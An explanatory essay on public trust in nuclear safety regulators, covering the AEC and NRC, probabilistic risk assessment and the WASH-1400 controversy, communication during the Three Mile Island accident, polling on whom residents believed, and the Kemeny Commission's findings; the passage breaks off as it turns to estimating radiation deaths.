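# Public trust in nuclear safety regulators after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

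## How regulators claim that a reactor is safe, and what it means to trust them

Nuclear safety regulators are public bodies that license nuclear power plants, write the rules for running them and inspect them to check that the rules are followed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this work in the United States. In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, did it until the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) took over in September 2012. Two accidents changed the standing of these regulators. On March 28, 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast, and three reactors melted down. After each accident, official investigators concluded that the regulator's conduct had contributed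 to it, and the country overhauled its oversight.

A reactor heats water to make steam, which drives a turbine. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the NRC sponsored, compares it to a teakettle. But the fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 7 percent of the earlier level, which is enough to melt the core if cooling water fails. A melted core can release radioactivity into the surrounding country. Much of the argument over reactor safety has therefore been about whether water will reach the fuel in an accident.

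### Who writes the safety case and who reads it

The company that runs a plant, the operator, supplies most of the evidence that the plant is safe. Its engineers and contractors design the plant, do the calculations and report faults. The regulator reviews what the operator submits, asks for more information, inspects the plant, and decides whether to give approval.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an American operator applied first for a construction permit and then, once the plant was built, for an operating license. Government staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of experts from outside the agency, examined each application. A board of one administrative law specialist and two technical experts then held a public hearing. The standard was "reasonable assurance" of safe operation, which is much less than proof. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island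 passed through all of these steps. Its operator, Metropolitan Edison, and a sister company first applied in April 1968 and received the operating license in February 1978. At the hearing, two local groups argued that the evacuation plans were unworkable. The NRC's staff answered that people in the path of a radioactive plume could get five miles away within three to six hours and avoid heavy exposure. State and county civil defense officials agreed, and the board sided with them.

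A resident of the Susquehanna Valley had no good way to judge that exchange. To check the operator, she would have needed the plant's drawings, its computer programs and a working knowledge of reactor engineering. To check the regulator, she would also have needed some idea of which questions the reviewers had failed to ask. She could not judge a reactor from everyday experience, as she could a car, because a badly designed reactor can run for years without an accident. Contesting a license also took money. In 1974 the Senate voted to give financial aid to citizen groups that did so, but House negotiators removed the provision. Experts were sometimes uncertain too. When the physicist Hans Bethe, a supporter of nuclear power, admitted at a public hearing that he could not say for certain that the safety systems would work as designed, a woman in the audience murmured, "they really don't have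 the answers, do they?"

### The design basis

The older form of safety claim covers a defined set of accidents and natural events, called the design basis. The operator must show that if any of these events happens, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe or an earthquake of a given strength (in Japan, the "standard seismic motion"), the plant will keep its core cool and its radioactivity inside. The claim does not cover events outside the design basis.

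So people often argue about which accidents a reactor should be designed to withstand. Metropolitan Edison had built the second Three Mile Island reactor to survive a collision with a large airplane. Opponents pointed out that some planes using Harrisburg's airport, about three miles upriver, could pose a greater threat than the design allowed for. An appeal board replied that the chance of a crash that would compromise the plant was exceedingly low. It agreed to hold more hearings but, in a sharply divided opinion, refused to stop the reactor in the meantime, and the NRC's commissioners upheld the decision in September 1978. The board had defended the limit of the design basis by saying that a worse crash was very unlikely, which is a different kind of claim from saying that the reactor would survive one and needs its own evidence.

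Safety claims can also fail for accidents that regulators have planned for. Every large American reactor relied on emergency pumps to flood the core if a main pipe broke. In late 1970 and early 1971, government researchers in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real one. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways besides size, and regulators had some reason to think the result would not apply to real reactors. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the industry, tried to keep the tests quiet and rushed out interim rules, and the news leaked.

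The hearings that followed ran for 125 days and filled 22,380 pages of transcript. They were the closest laypeople came in this period to checking a safety claim. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, had no training in nuclear technology but learned enough to question witnesses under oath. He asked Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor research, which experiments supported the assumptions in the calculations, and Shaw repeatedly could not recall. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote to the AEC's chairman of his "basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations" that nobody had tested at full scale. In December 1973 the AEC tightened its rules, lowering the permitted peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, among other changes. Ford's side thought this was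 cosmetic, while the industry thought it was ruinous. Outsiders had got the temperature limit lowered, but they had needed a year and a half of access to documents and witnesses.

### A regulator that was also a promoter

Congress had given the AEC two jobs in 1954, to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to protect the public from its hazards. The agency therefore had a conflict of interest by statute, whatever its officials did. People who distrusted it suspected what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Showing capture requires evidence of how the agency behaved.

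Walker gives evidence both for and against the view that the industry had captured the AEC. The AEC moved money from safety research to a new type of reactor that its leaders wanted to promote, and Shaw forbade researchers on the emergency-cooling experiments to discuss their work with the agency's own regulatory staff. But that staff wrote the stricter cooling rules over the industry's objections, and in 1971 the chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry meeting that the AEC would act as a referee and would not fight the industry's battles. Walker concludes that the double mandate inclined the AEC to sympathize with the industry but did not make it obedient. That seems about right, and it suggests that an agency can be partly captured.

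By 1973 even the AEC wanted to end the arrangement under which it both developed and regulated nuclear power. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work on January 19, 1975. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's last chairman, had told a House committee that the split would "eliminate the appearance of regulatory and developmental conflicts". Daniel Ford objected that Congress was leaving power with the same people who had performed badly. His objection had some basis, since nearly all of the NRC's roughly two thousand staff came from the AEC.

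Ray hoped that a new agency would win more of the public's trust, while Ford doubted that a new name had made the regulator more trustworthy. Trust is the public's reliance on a regulator, and trustworthiness is whether the regulator deserves that reliance. The public may trust a lax regulator for years because nothing has gone wrong yet, and a careful regulator may fail to win back lost trust, since later experiments suggest that people lose trust faster than they gain it.

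### Probabilistic risk assessment

Newer safety claims are numerical and come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. They begin with the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and NRC guidance tells them to estimate how often to expect each one. They then draw an event tree, which branches at every point where a safety system or an operator either works or fails. A fault tree breaks each failure down into its causes, such as a dead pump or a closed valve. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of one path to a damaged core. The sum over all such paths is the plant's core damage frequency, which is the result of a Level 1 assessment, as NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* explains. In Level 2, according to NRC's *Probabilistic Risk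 Assessment (PRA)*, analysts estimate how often radioactivity would escape from the plant.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and this assumption is the method's weakest point. Two pumps that each fail once in a hundred demands will both fail once in ten thousand, unless something disables them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire burned about two thousand cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling of one reactor and part of another's. The method can also overestimate risk, because staff may improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry when they got water to the core by other means, and improvisation is as hard to model as common-cause failure.

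A hypothetical fleet of 94 reactors, about the size of the American one, might have a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. The fleet would then have 94 × 0.0001 = 0.0094 core-damage events a year, or one in about 106 years. Over 20 years it would run for 1,880 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one event would be 1 − 0.9999^1,880, or roughly 17 percent. An official who quotes only the 1 in 10,000 figure is telling the truth but leaving out the risk across the whole fleet. Core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant, since the containment building may hold.

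Plant operators also do many of these risk calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) complained that the NRC required plant owners to do the calculations without setting minimum standards for them, and that the owners left out the used fuel in storage pools. The group's evidence was already decades old when it posted this critique online. The NRC keeps its own risk models for every operating American plant, so it can rerun an operator's figures, which a newspaper reader can't do.

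### The Reactor Safety Study and its withdrawn summary

The AEC began the first big calculation of this kind in the summer of 1972 to help it advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what operators owe after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about sixty people for three years at a cost of about four million dollars. They worked mainly at AEC headquarters, where an AEC official ran the project day to day. The result, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is better known by its document number, WASH-1400.

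Most people who read any of the Reactor Safety Study read the executive summary. In it, Rasmussen's team estimated a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. They wrote that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A footnote explained that this comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team also declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable, which they thought was a matter for "a broader segment of society". The NRC was less cautious when it published the study on October 30, 1975, nine months after the agency was created. In the press release, its chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive", and the agency assured reporters that it had carefully considered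 more than 1,800 pages of comments.

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, among them Frank von Hippel of Princeton and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. In September 1978 Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study honest and its method sound. They could not say whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much. Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of common-cause failures. They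 were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded.

The summary allowed for an error of a factor of five either way in its probabilities. In the illustration above, that turns the 17 percent into a range of about 4 to 61 percent, and Lewis's group thought the real band was wider still. Operating experience could not narrow it much. American reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melted core, but even at the alarming rate of 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would be a 13 percent chance of a record that clean. Von Hippel alone doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. On the utilities' side, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the figures were probably quite pessimistic and could be too optimistic by a factor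 of less than four at most.

The reviewers' complaint that bears most on trust is that the report was hard to check. They called it "inscrutable" because specialists could not follow a calculation from start to finish. They also found that the study's staff had evaded or ignored some cogent criticism. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was not a summary. In his view, it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

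Hendrie, by then the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a new policy statement on January 18, 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, conceded that the peer review had been inadequate and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It still favored wider use of the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and issued a formal policy on PRA in 1995 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement*, 2021).

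Harold Denton, who headed reactor regulation at the NRC, surveyed his staff in December 1978 and found only a few licensing matters in which the study had played a substantive part. But most of the agency's letters on the subject had not given proper caveats about the uncertainties, and he asked whether the results had served to "improperly allay concerns". Stephen Lewis, an NRC lawyer, sent Denton's memorandum to the parties to a licensing case (Lewis, 1979).

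News coverage did not distinguish between the summary of WASH-1400 and the study itself. Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) was a fairly typical headline, and a presenter introducing The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* on public television spoke of reassurance that the government "had been peddling". In a reply to a January 1979 letter, which the NRC (2024) has since released, the agency insisted that it had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400 and had only accepted the Lewis report. The agency had behaved better than in 1975, but the press gave it little credit.

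The Three Mile Island accident happened sixty-nine days after the policy statement. It combined a small leak, a routine upset and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had concluded were important contributors to the risk. Lewis's group had faulted the NRC for not reflecting that conclusion in its priorities.

### What pollsters measure

Pollsters ask at least three different questions about nuclear power, and commentators often mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. Firebaugh's May 1980 research memorandum, *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*, includes an example of each from the pollster Louis Harris.

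| Question | Date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you favor building more nuclear plants? | January 1980 | 50% in favor, 38% opposed |
| How safe are nuclear plants? | October 1978 | 26% very safe, 38% somewhat safe |
| The same, just after Three Mile Island | April 1979 | 21% very safe, 46% somewhat safe |
| How much confidence do you have in what these groups say on nuclear energy? | Reported in 1976 | "A great deal": scientists 58%, NRC 39%, leading environmentalists 34% |

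Support for building nuclear plants depends on much besides safety. In Harris polling, the share of people who thought a local plant worthwhile varied by some 60 points depending on how much cheaper its electricity would be than other power. Communities that already had a plant, with its jobs and tax revenue, were more supportive than the country as a whole. Belief in safety can hold steady while support falls. Before the accident, 64 percent of people thought plants were "very" or "somewhat" safe, and just after it 67 percent did, although fewer said "very safe."

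Neither figure measures trust in the regulator. People may think plants are safe because scientists or a neighbor who works at one told them so, without having any opinion of the NRC, while others may think reactors are dangerous but rely on the NRC to limit the danger. The confidence question comes closest, but Harris asked it before the accident, so on its own it can't show how Three Mile Island affected the NRC's standing.

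People who believe that nuclear power causes few deaths in an average year may still not feel reassured. In one study that Firebaugh cites, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies. In a follow-up, another group of members estimated that it would kill about 20 Americans in an average year, compared with 28,000 for motor vehicles. Their estimate was already close to the official message about ordinary years, and they were probably worried about something other than an average year.

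## Who was believed during the Three Mile Island accident

The accident began at about four in the morning on Wednesday, March 28, 1979, when the pumps that supplied water for making steam in the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the control-room staff thought the system held too much water and turned them off. After about 100 minutes, the top of the fuel was out of the water and overheating. After about four hours, nearly 20 tons of molten material reached the bottom of the reactor vessel. The staff needed 16 hours to get water flowing steadily again, and by then at least 45 percent of the core had melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the surrounding area. Harold Denton, by then retired from the NRC, gave these figures to a Senate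 subcommittee in 2009. He said the core would not have been damaged if the staff had left the emergency pumps running.

### From Wednesday to Friday

In its first statement, Metropolitan Edison described a shutdown after a pump malfunction, predicted that the reactor would be out of service for about a week, and reported no significant radiation. William Scranton, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, relied on the company when he told reporters on the morning of the accident that everything was under control. That afternoon he told them that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

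The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that Metropolitan Edison lost its credibility with officials and the press in the first three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. The commission did not find a systematic attempt at a cover-up. Its account of the period before the accident partly criticizes the press. Metropolitan Edison had always insisted that the plant was safe, but its weekly press releases had also disclosed difficulties with the new reactor. Local reporters often did not understand the releases and did not pursue them.

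On Thursday an NRC official at the site told reporters that the danger to people outside the plant was over. On Friday morning, March 30, plant staff vented radioactive gas, and a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the stack. NRC officials at headquarters in Maryland had just estimated that a gas release could produce the same dose rate on the ground outside the plant, so they took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. But gas thins out quickly as it drifts from a stack, and the levels where people lived were far lower.

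Governor Richard Thornburgh called Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, before acting on the recommendation. He advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, and later advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, but he did not order a general evacuation. Nearby schools closed. Hendrie acknowledged that his staff had made a mistake, but still thought the most vulnerable people should leave as a precaution, since nobody could say what the reactor would do next. The Washington Post's *Russia covering nuclear accident*, an editorial about a later accident, recalls Hendrie's remark that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

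John Herbein, a vice president of Metropolitan Edison, met reporters the same morning and gave them a much lower radiation figure than the 1,200 they had already heard. He also said he did not see why the company had to tell them everything it did. The company understood the radiation levels more accurately than NRC headquarters did, but after two days of slow admissions, few reporters were inclined to believe it.

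### The hydrogen bubble

The next false alarm, about hydrogen in the reactor, also came from the NRC. When the fuel's metal casing overheated, it reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. Some of the gas escaped into the containment building, where it mixed with air and exploded on the first day. The building withstood the explosion. More hydrogen collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel.

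Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen. Radiation was splitting water in the vessel into hydrogen and some oxygen, and NRC analysts feared that enough oxygen would build up for the bubble to explode. According to Denton, they modeled this incorrectly at first because they left out the reaction that recombines oxygen with hydrogen dissolved in the water. The water was full of dissolved hydrogen, so oxygen recombined essentially as soon as it formed and could not build up in the bubble.

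On Saturday, March 31, Hendrie told reporters in Maryland that the NRC might want a precautionary evacuation while engineers dealt with the bubble. That evening the Associated Press, relying on officials at headquarters, reported that the bubble could become explosive. Denton later described the mood around Harrisburg that night as "near-hysteria". His deputy at the site, Victor Stello, had concluded by then that an explosion was impossible, and Denton told reporters that the public was in no immediate danger. President Carter toured the plant on Sunday, and by Monday the staff had reduced the bubble to an insignificant size. Denton was recalling his own team's work thirty years later, so his account may favor the people at the site, but he also acknowledged his agency's original modeling error.

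### Harold Denton as the single source

Hendrie had sent Denton to Pennsylvania on Friday morning to take charge of the NRC's response, and the White House supplied a helicopter. Denton would also be the President's contact at the site. Thornburgh's office and the White House informally agreed that Denton would issue all statements from the site on the condition of the plant, the governor's office would speak about evacuation and other protective measures, and the White House would coordinate comment on federal relief.

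Denton asked the utility to tell him about any planned change at the plant beforehand, and he put NRC staff in the control room around the clock. Within days he had more than 100 people at the site. He held a press conference with the governor in the state capitol every night and also gave daily public briefings in Middletown, the nearest town.

Reporters and residents had sensible reasons to believe Denton, although they could not check his statements about the core any better than the company's. He did not sell the plant's electricity, but he had a stake in the matter because his office at the NRC licensed reactors. His own people were watching the instruments, so he did not have to rely on the utility's account. He spoke beside a governor who would have to answer to the same residents, and he came back the next day to face anyone he had misled. On Saturday night he contradicted an alarm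 from his own agency, and by Monday events had shown he was right. These reasons are inferences from how he worked, and none of the polls described below asked about him by name.

The Kemeny Commission credited the arrangement with bringing some order out of chaos but listed two problems with it. Nobody had the job of collecting information on radiation releases outside the plant and making it readily available. Denton recalled that the Department of Energy was sampling the environment extensively, so the problem was less a shortage of measurements than the lack of one place where reporters could get them. The plan also gave the utility no specific role in informing the public, although its engineers knew the plant best. The engineers now reported to the NRC, and reporters got the NRC's account of what they said.

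The arrangement also left reporters with only one informed source on the state of the reactor, so they could not compare two accounts or ask each source about the other's. Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had built the reactor, could have been a second source, but it had decided in the first days not to comment, even when its officials believed that others were giving the public misinformation. The arrangement therefore depended heavily on Denton being right. It also did not stop the bubble story, which reached the press through NRC headquarters a day after the agreement took effect.

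### What the press quoted

Many people blamed the press for the fear. To check this, the commission's staff sorted the statements that news organizations had quoted about the state of the accident into reassuring and alarming ones, and found more reassuring ones overall. In a separate, qualitative review of 42 newspapers from around the country, they found that the vast majority covered the accident much as the wire services, the networks and the big national papers did. A few gave a more frightening and misleading impression through their headlines, graphics and choice of material.

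The count is good evidence that reporters did not simply collect the most frightening quotations. It is weaker evidence of how readers felt, because it treats all reassuring statements alike, and a reassurance from a company that had already retracted several may not calm readers and may even worry them. The count also cannot show that the coverage was accurate, because the commission said it was not assessing how alarming the accident really was.

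The commission was more critical of the help reporters got. Neither Metropolitan Edison nor the NRC had a specific plan for informing the public in an accident, and together they supplied too few people who could explain technical matters. Many reporters had no scientific background. They struggled most with radiation releases and with statements about the probability of a meltdown or an explosion. Their sources were often unsure of these probabilities too.

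Residents' answers about the news coverage depended on how pollsters asked. In June 1980, 62 percent of adults living within five miles of the plant agreed with the statement that newspapers and television had been unfair and had blown things out of proportion. When asked earlier in the same interview to describe their main reactions to the accident in their own words, only 7 percent mentioned media exaggeration, while 27 percent mentioned confusion or conflicting reports.

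### Who left

People could also show whom they believed by leaving or staying. In July and August 1979, Mountain West Research surveyed households around the plant by telephone. The NRC paid for the survey, which Denton's office had requested. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980) reported the results to Denton. Budnitz, who by then directed the NRC's research, put the sample at approximately 1,500 households, but the quotas he listed add up to 1,372: 450 within five miles of the plant, 350 from five to ten miles, 200 from ten to fifteen miles, and 372 in twelve places 25 to 55 miles away.

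About 144,000 people left, or 39 percent of everyone living within 15 miles, and other surveys produced somewhat higher estimates. Thornburgh had advised only pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, so most of the 144,000 left without official advice. On average, they traveled 100 miles and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives, and each household that left spent $198.

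The 144,000 people who left did not necessarily disbelieve officials. A family that thinks the governor is probably right may still spend a few days with relatives, since the inconvenience is small compared with the harm they could face if he is wrong. Official advice also varied. Within two days, officials told people to stay indoors, advised some to leave and discussed a wider evacuation. The survey also covered how people had received information, but Budnitz's summary has no figures on how far they believed it.

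### Whom people said they believed

The best figures on who was believed come from two polls that the utility and its parent company, General Public Utilities, paid for. Field Research Corporation, an independent polling firm, designed and ran the survey described in *Public Opinion in Pennsylvania Toward the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1980). It interviewed 2,033 adults by telephone between June 18 and 30, 1980, and asked how reliable ten sources were on nuclear power. Of these adults, 623 lived within five miles of the plant, 605 lived about five to 25 miles away and 805 lived in the rest of the state.

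The second poll, reported in *Pennsylvania Public Opinion Relating to the Situation at Three Mile Island* (1981), covered twenty sources. Field interviewed 1,085 adults face to face between March 12 and 25, 1981. The consultants Winner/Wagner and Associates wrote two versions of the questionnaire. Each respondent answered only one, so the ratings may be based on about half of the interviews. In both polls, Field completed interviews with a little over 40 percent of the households or people it counted as eligible.

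The table gives the answers of people living near the plant.

| Source of information | 1980, five to 25 miles away: "very" / "not too" reliable | 1981, within 25 miles: "very" / "not too" believable |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists from universities and independent laboratories | 44% / 6% | 49% / 7% |
| Scientists from the nuclear industry | 47% / 11% | 48% / 13% |
| NRC | 32% / 16% | 37% / 18% |
| Environmental protection organizations | 23% / 13% | 31% / 18% |
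| Anti-nuclear groups | 6% / 45% | 8% / 48% |
| The utility's officials or officers | 6% / 50% | 5% / 58% |

The utility came last in both columns. The NRC did much better, although it had caused both of the worst false alarms. These results are believable partly because the utility paid for the poll and neither result favored it. By 1981 General Public Utilities was suing the federal government over the accident, so it would have gained little from a poll in which people trusted the regulator more than the company.

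In 1981 Field also asked about the chief nuclear engineer of General Public Utilities, and 25 percent of people near the plant called that person very believable, compared with 5 percent for the company's officers. Scientists employed by the nuclear industry rated about as well as those at universities. Respondents seem to have cared more about technical knowledge than about who employed the expert, though they may have rated "scientists" as a group higher than they would have rated a particular scientist. Sixteen percent called staff members of the commissions that had investigated the accident very believable, and 54 percent called them somewhat believable.

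In the 1981 poll, 37 percent of people near the plant called the NRC very believable, compared with 22 percent in the rest of eastern Pennsylvania. In 1980, however, the share calling it very reliable was 31 or 32 percent at every distance, and people within five miles were somewhat more likely than others to call it "not too reliable". Since only one of the two polls suggests greater trust near the plant, they are weak evidence that Denton's daily briefings had a lasting effect.

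Field measured opinion one and two years after the accident, when residents had also lived through arguments over the cleanup. In 1980, 48 percent of residents within five miles of the plant were dissatisfied with the cleanup. Asked who was not doing a proper job, 24 percent of all residents in that area named the utility and 17 percent named the NRC. *Risk cognition and the public*, a study of attitudes over three years, found that respondents thought trust in both government and utility companies was continuing to erode. Most still wanted nuclear plants to keep operating, with better safeguards.

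### Whether the NRC's errors did the harm

Some defenders of nuclear power argue that the NRC's mistakes harmed people and the radiation did not. A misread measurement led to Friday's advice, and a bad calculation led to Saturday's panic. The measured releases support the claim about radiation. Denton told the Senate that the plant had released about a millionth as much iodine-131, a particularly hazardous radioactive substance, as Chernobyl did in 1986. The Kemeny Commission found that the main effect on health was mental stress, and Mountain West estimated that people within 15 miles had net losses of $9 million.

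I think the argument is right about the bubble but only partly right about the rest. Nobody has separated the loss of trust caused by the NRC's errors from the loss that any serious accident would have caused, and residents already had reason to be afraid on Wednesday, when the company's story began to change. The lack of a central source of information on radiation probably also did some lasting damage. In 1980, 14 percent of people within five miles of the plant believed they had received a dangerous dose, and another 25 percent did not know whether they had.

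The argument also leaves out an error in the opposite direction. Denton recalled that during the accident and for years afterwards, engineers widely believed that most of the damage was to the fuel's casing and not to the fuel itself. They inferred this from computer simulations and from measurements taken outside the containment building. Officials who feared the bubble were wrong, but the reactor was in a much worse state than almost anyone was telling the public, including the people it had most reason to believe. Engineers learned how much of the core was gone only when they first looked inside it.

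## The Kemeny Commission and its verdict on the regulator

President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the accident. He wanted it to explain what had gone wrong technically and to assess the utility, the emergency response, the NRC's oversight of the plant and the information the public had received. He said its recommendations would make it possible to prevent any future nuclear accident. But the commissioners wrote in *The Need for Change* (1979), their report to him of October 30, that they did not claim their recommendations were enough to make nuclear power safe.

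### Twelve members and six months

John Kemeny, the chairman, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Carter's other choices included Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona; Lloyd McBride, president of the United Steelworkers; Russell Peterson, president of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group; and Anne Trunk, a resident of Middletown. An industrialist, a lawyer, a sociologist, a journalism professor and a medical administrator also served. Only two members, Thomas Pigford and Theodore Taylor, had made careers in nuclear technology. Pigford chaired the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley, and Taylor, who lectured at Princeton, had designed nuclear weapons.

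Most commissioners were therefore little better prepared to judge a reactor than the residents of Middletown. But they had a technical staff, lawyers and power from Congress to subpoena witnesses. They took more than 150 formal depositions, interviewed many more people and heard sworn testimony in public. They collected enough material to fill about 300 feet of shelves and promised all of it to the National Archives. *Commission Hearings* (1979) is a transcript of the questioning at one Saturday session.

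The six-month limit made the findings harder to check. Pigford complained in his statement attached to the report, *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, that the deadline had left little time to review the staff reports that were supposed to support the findings. Some of those reports were still unfinished when he wrote.

The commissioners also noted that they had examined one accident at one plant, and had not studied the whole industry, the disposal of radioactive waste or the risks of other energy sources. They took no position on whether the country should go on building reactors. At the time, 72 reactors were operating and another 92 plants had construction permits.

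### Beyond operator error

In the summer of 1979, the NRC's staff finished an investigation that blamed the accident mostly on human error, according to Time's *Human error is to blame*. At the time, Metropolitan Edison was showing visitors a film, across the river from the plant, that blamed equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and mistakes by plant staff. Each explanation suited the organization that gave it, because the NRC placed most of the fault in the utility's control room and the utility spread it more widely.

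The commissioners agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the control-room staff had left the emergency pumps running, but they also examined why trained people had turned them off. They found that the training had covered normal running and given too little attention to serious accidents, and that the written procedures were confusing enough to lead operators to take the wrong action. The operators had also received no clear instructions based on earlier accidents. The NRC shared responsibility for these failures because it licensed the operators and monitored their training.

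Witnesses repeatedly used the word "mindset". Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, used it five times in ten minutes at one hearing. He described an assumption that operators were "a force for good", and that leaving them out of a safety analysis could therefore only make it more cautious. The commissioners traced this assumption to the industry's good record. After years of operation without evidence that any member of the public had been hurt, the belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction, which left people little reason to look for hazards.

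The commissioners also thought that the NRC and the industry had come to equate following the rules with safety. The rules were so many and so complex that engineers at the utilities, the suppliers and the agency spent immense effort showing that a plant met them. That left less attention for hazards that no rule covered.

The rules concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe. Engineers had studied this kind of accident thoroughly, and it requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it. A small leak is much more likely, and it develops slowly enough for people to make decisions and mistakes. The critics of the early 1970s had done little to correct the emphasis on large breaks, because the long hearings on emergency cooling had the same focus.

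The report gives an example of how the classification of equipment could go wrong. The NRC concentrated its review on items it called "safety-related". The relief valve that stuck open was not on that list because a second valve behind it, the block valve, could shut off the flow. The block valve was not on the list either, because the relief valve was in front of it. Pigford replied that the list itself was not at fault, since analysts could not assume that an item off the list would work in an accident. He thought the analysts had overlooked the chance that such an item might start an accident, and that badly trained operators might then defeat the safety system. His account is more precise, but it still means the NRC missed the valve.

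### The warning from Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, came from Babcock & Wilcox. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and operators used the water level in that tank to judge how much water the whole system held. As pressure fell, some of the water elsewhere in the system boiled. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose even as the system lost water. The operators turned off the emergency pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do eighteen months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the staff found the open valve after about twenty minutes, so the core was not damaged.

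Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances. He urged the company in the strongest terms to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An NRC official had also pointed out the danger in January 1978, but the agency did not alert the utilities.

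The Davis-Besse episode is the commission's best evidence against the regulator. The NRC and the industry both claimed to learn from experience, but in this case the right lesson was written down and never reached anyone who could use it. No member of the public, even one who attended the licensing hearing, could have discovered this at the time, because the lesson was in a private company's internal memorandum. The commissioners found the memorandum because they could demand documents and question the people who had written and received them.

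### What the commissioners wanted done with the NRC

The commissioners saw evidence that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. They concluded that the agency had sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience. They wrote that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, was "unable to fulfill its responsibility for providing an acceptable level of safety".

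Pigford objected that balancing safety against cost and delay is part of any regulator's job and does not by itself show a promotional attitude. He had a point, because a regulator that rejected an expensive change with little benefit would look, from outside, much like one doing the industry a favor. The failure to act on the Davis-Besse warning is harder to explain as such a tradeoff, since a notice to operators would have cost very little, but it is consistent with disorganization. The commission's evidence does not settle how much of the NRC's behavior came from sympathy with the industry and how much from poor management.

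The Kemeny Commission found that the five commissioners who ran the NRC were unclear about their own role. Its main remedy was to replace them with a single administrator, whom the President would appoint and hold responsible, and to create a separate presidential committee to oversee the agency's work. Carter kept the five-member commission.

The commissioners also predicted that unless parts of the industry and the NRC changed fundamentally, "they will over time totally destroy public confidence" and so bring about the end of nuclear power. Officials and utilities had often treated public fear as a communication problem. The commission criticized their communication too, but it expected confidence to depend on how they ran and regulated the plants. It offered no polling for this forecast, and "totally" was a strong word given that many Pennsylvanians still rated the NRC as reliable in 1980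 and 1981.

### Seven-tenths of a death

The commission also had to tell residents whether the radiation would kill anyone. A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, so nobody could count the victims. Scientists instead estimate the number by multiplying the population's estimated dose by an assumed risk per unit of dose. They disagree about that risk at low doses because most of the evidence comes from people who received much higher ones.

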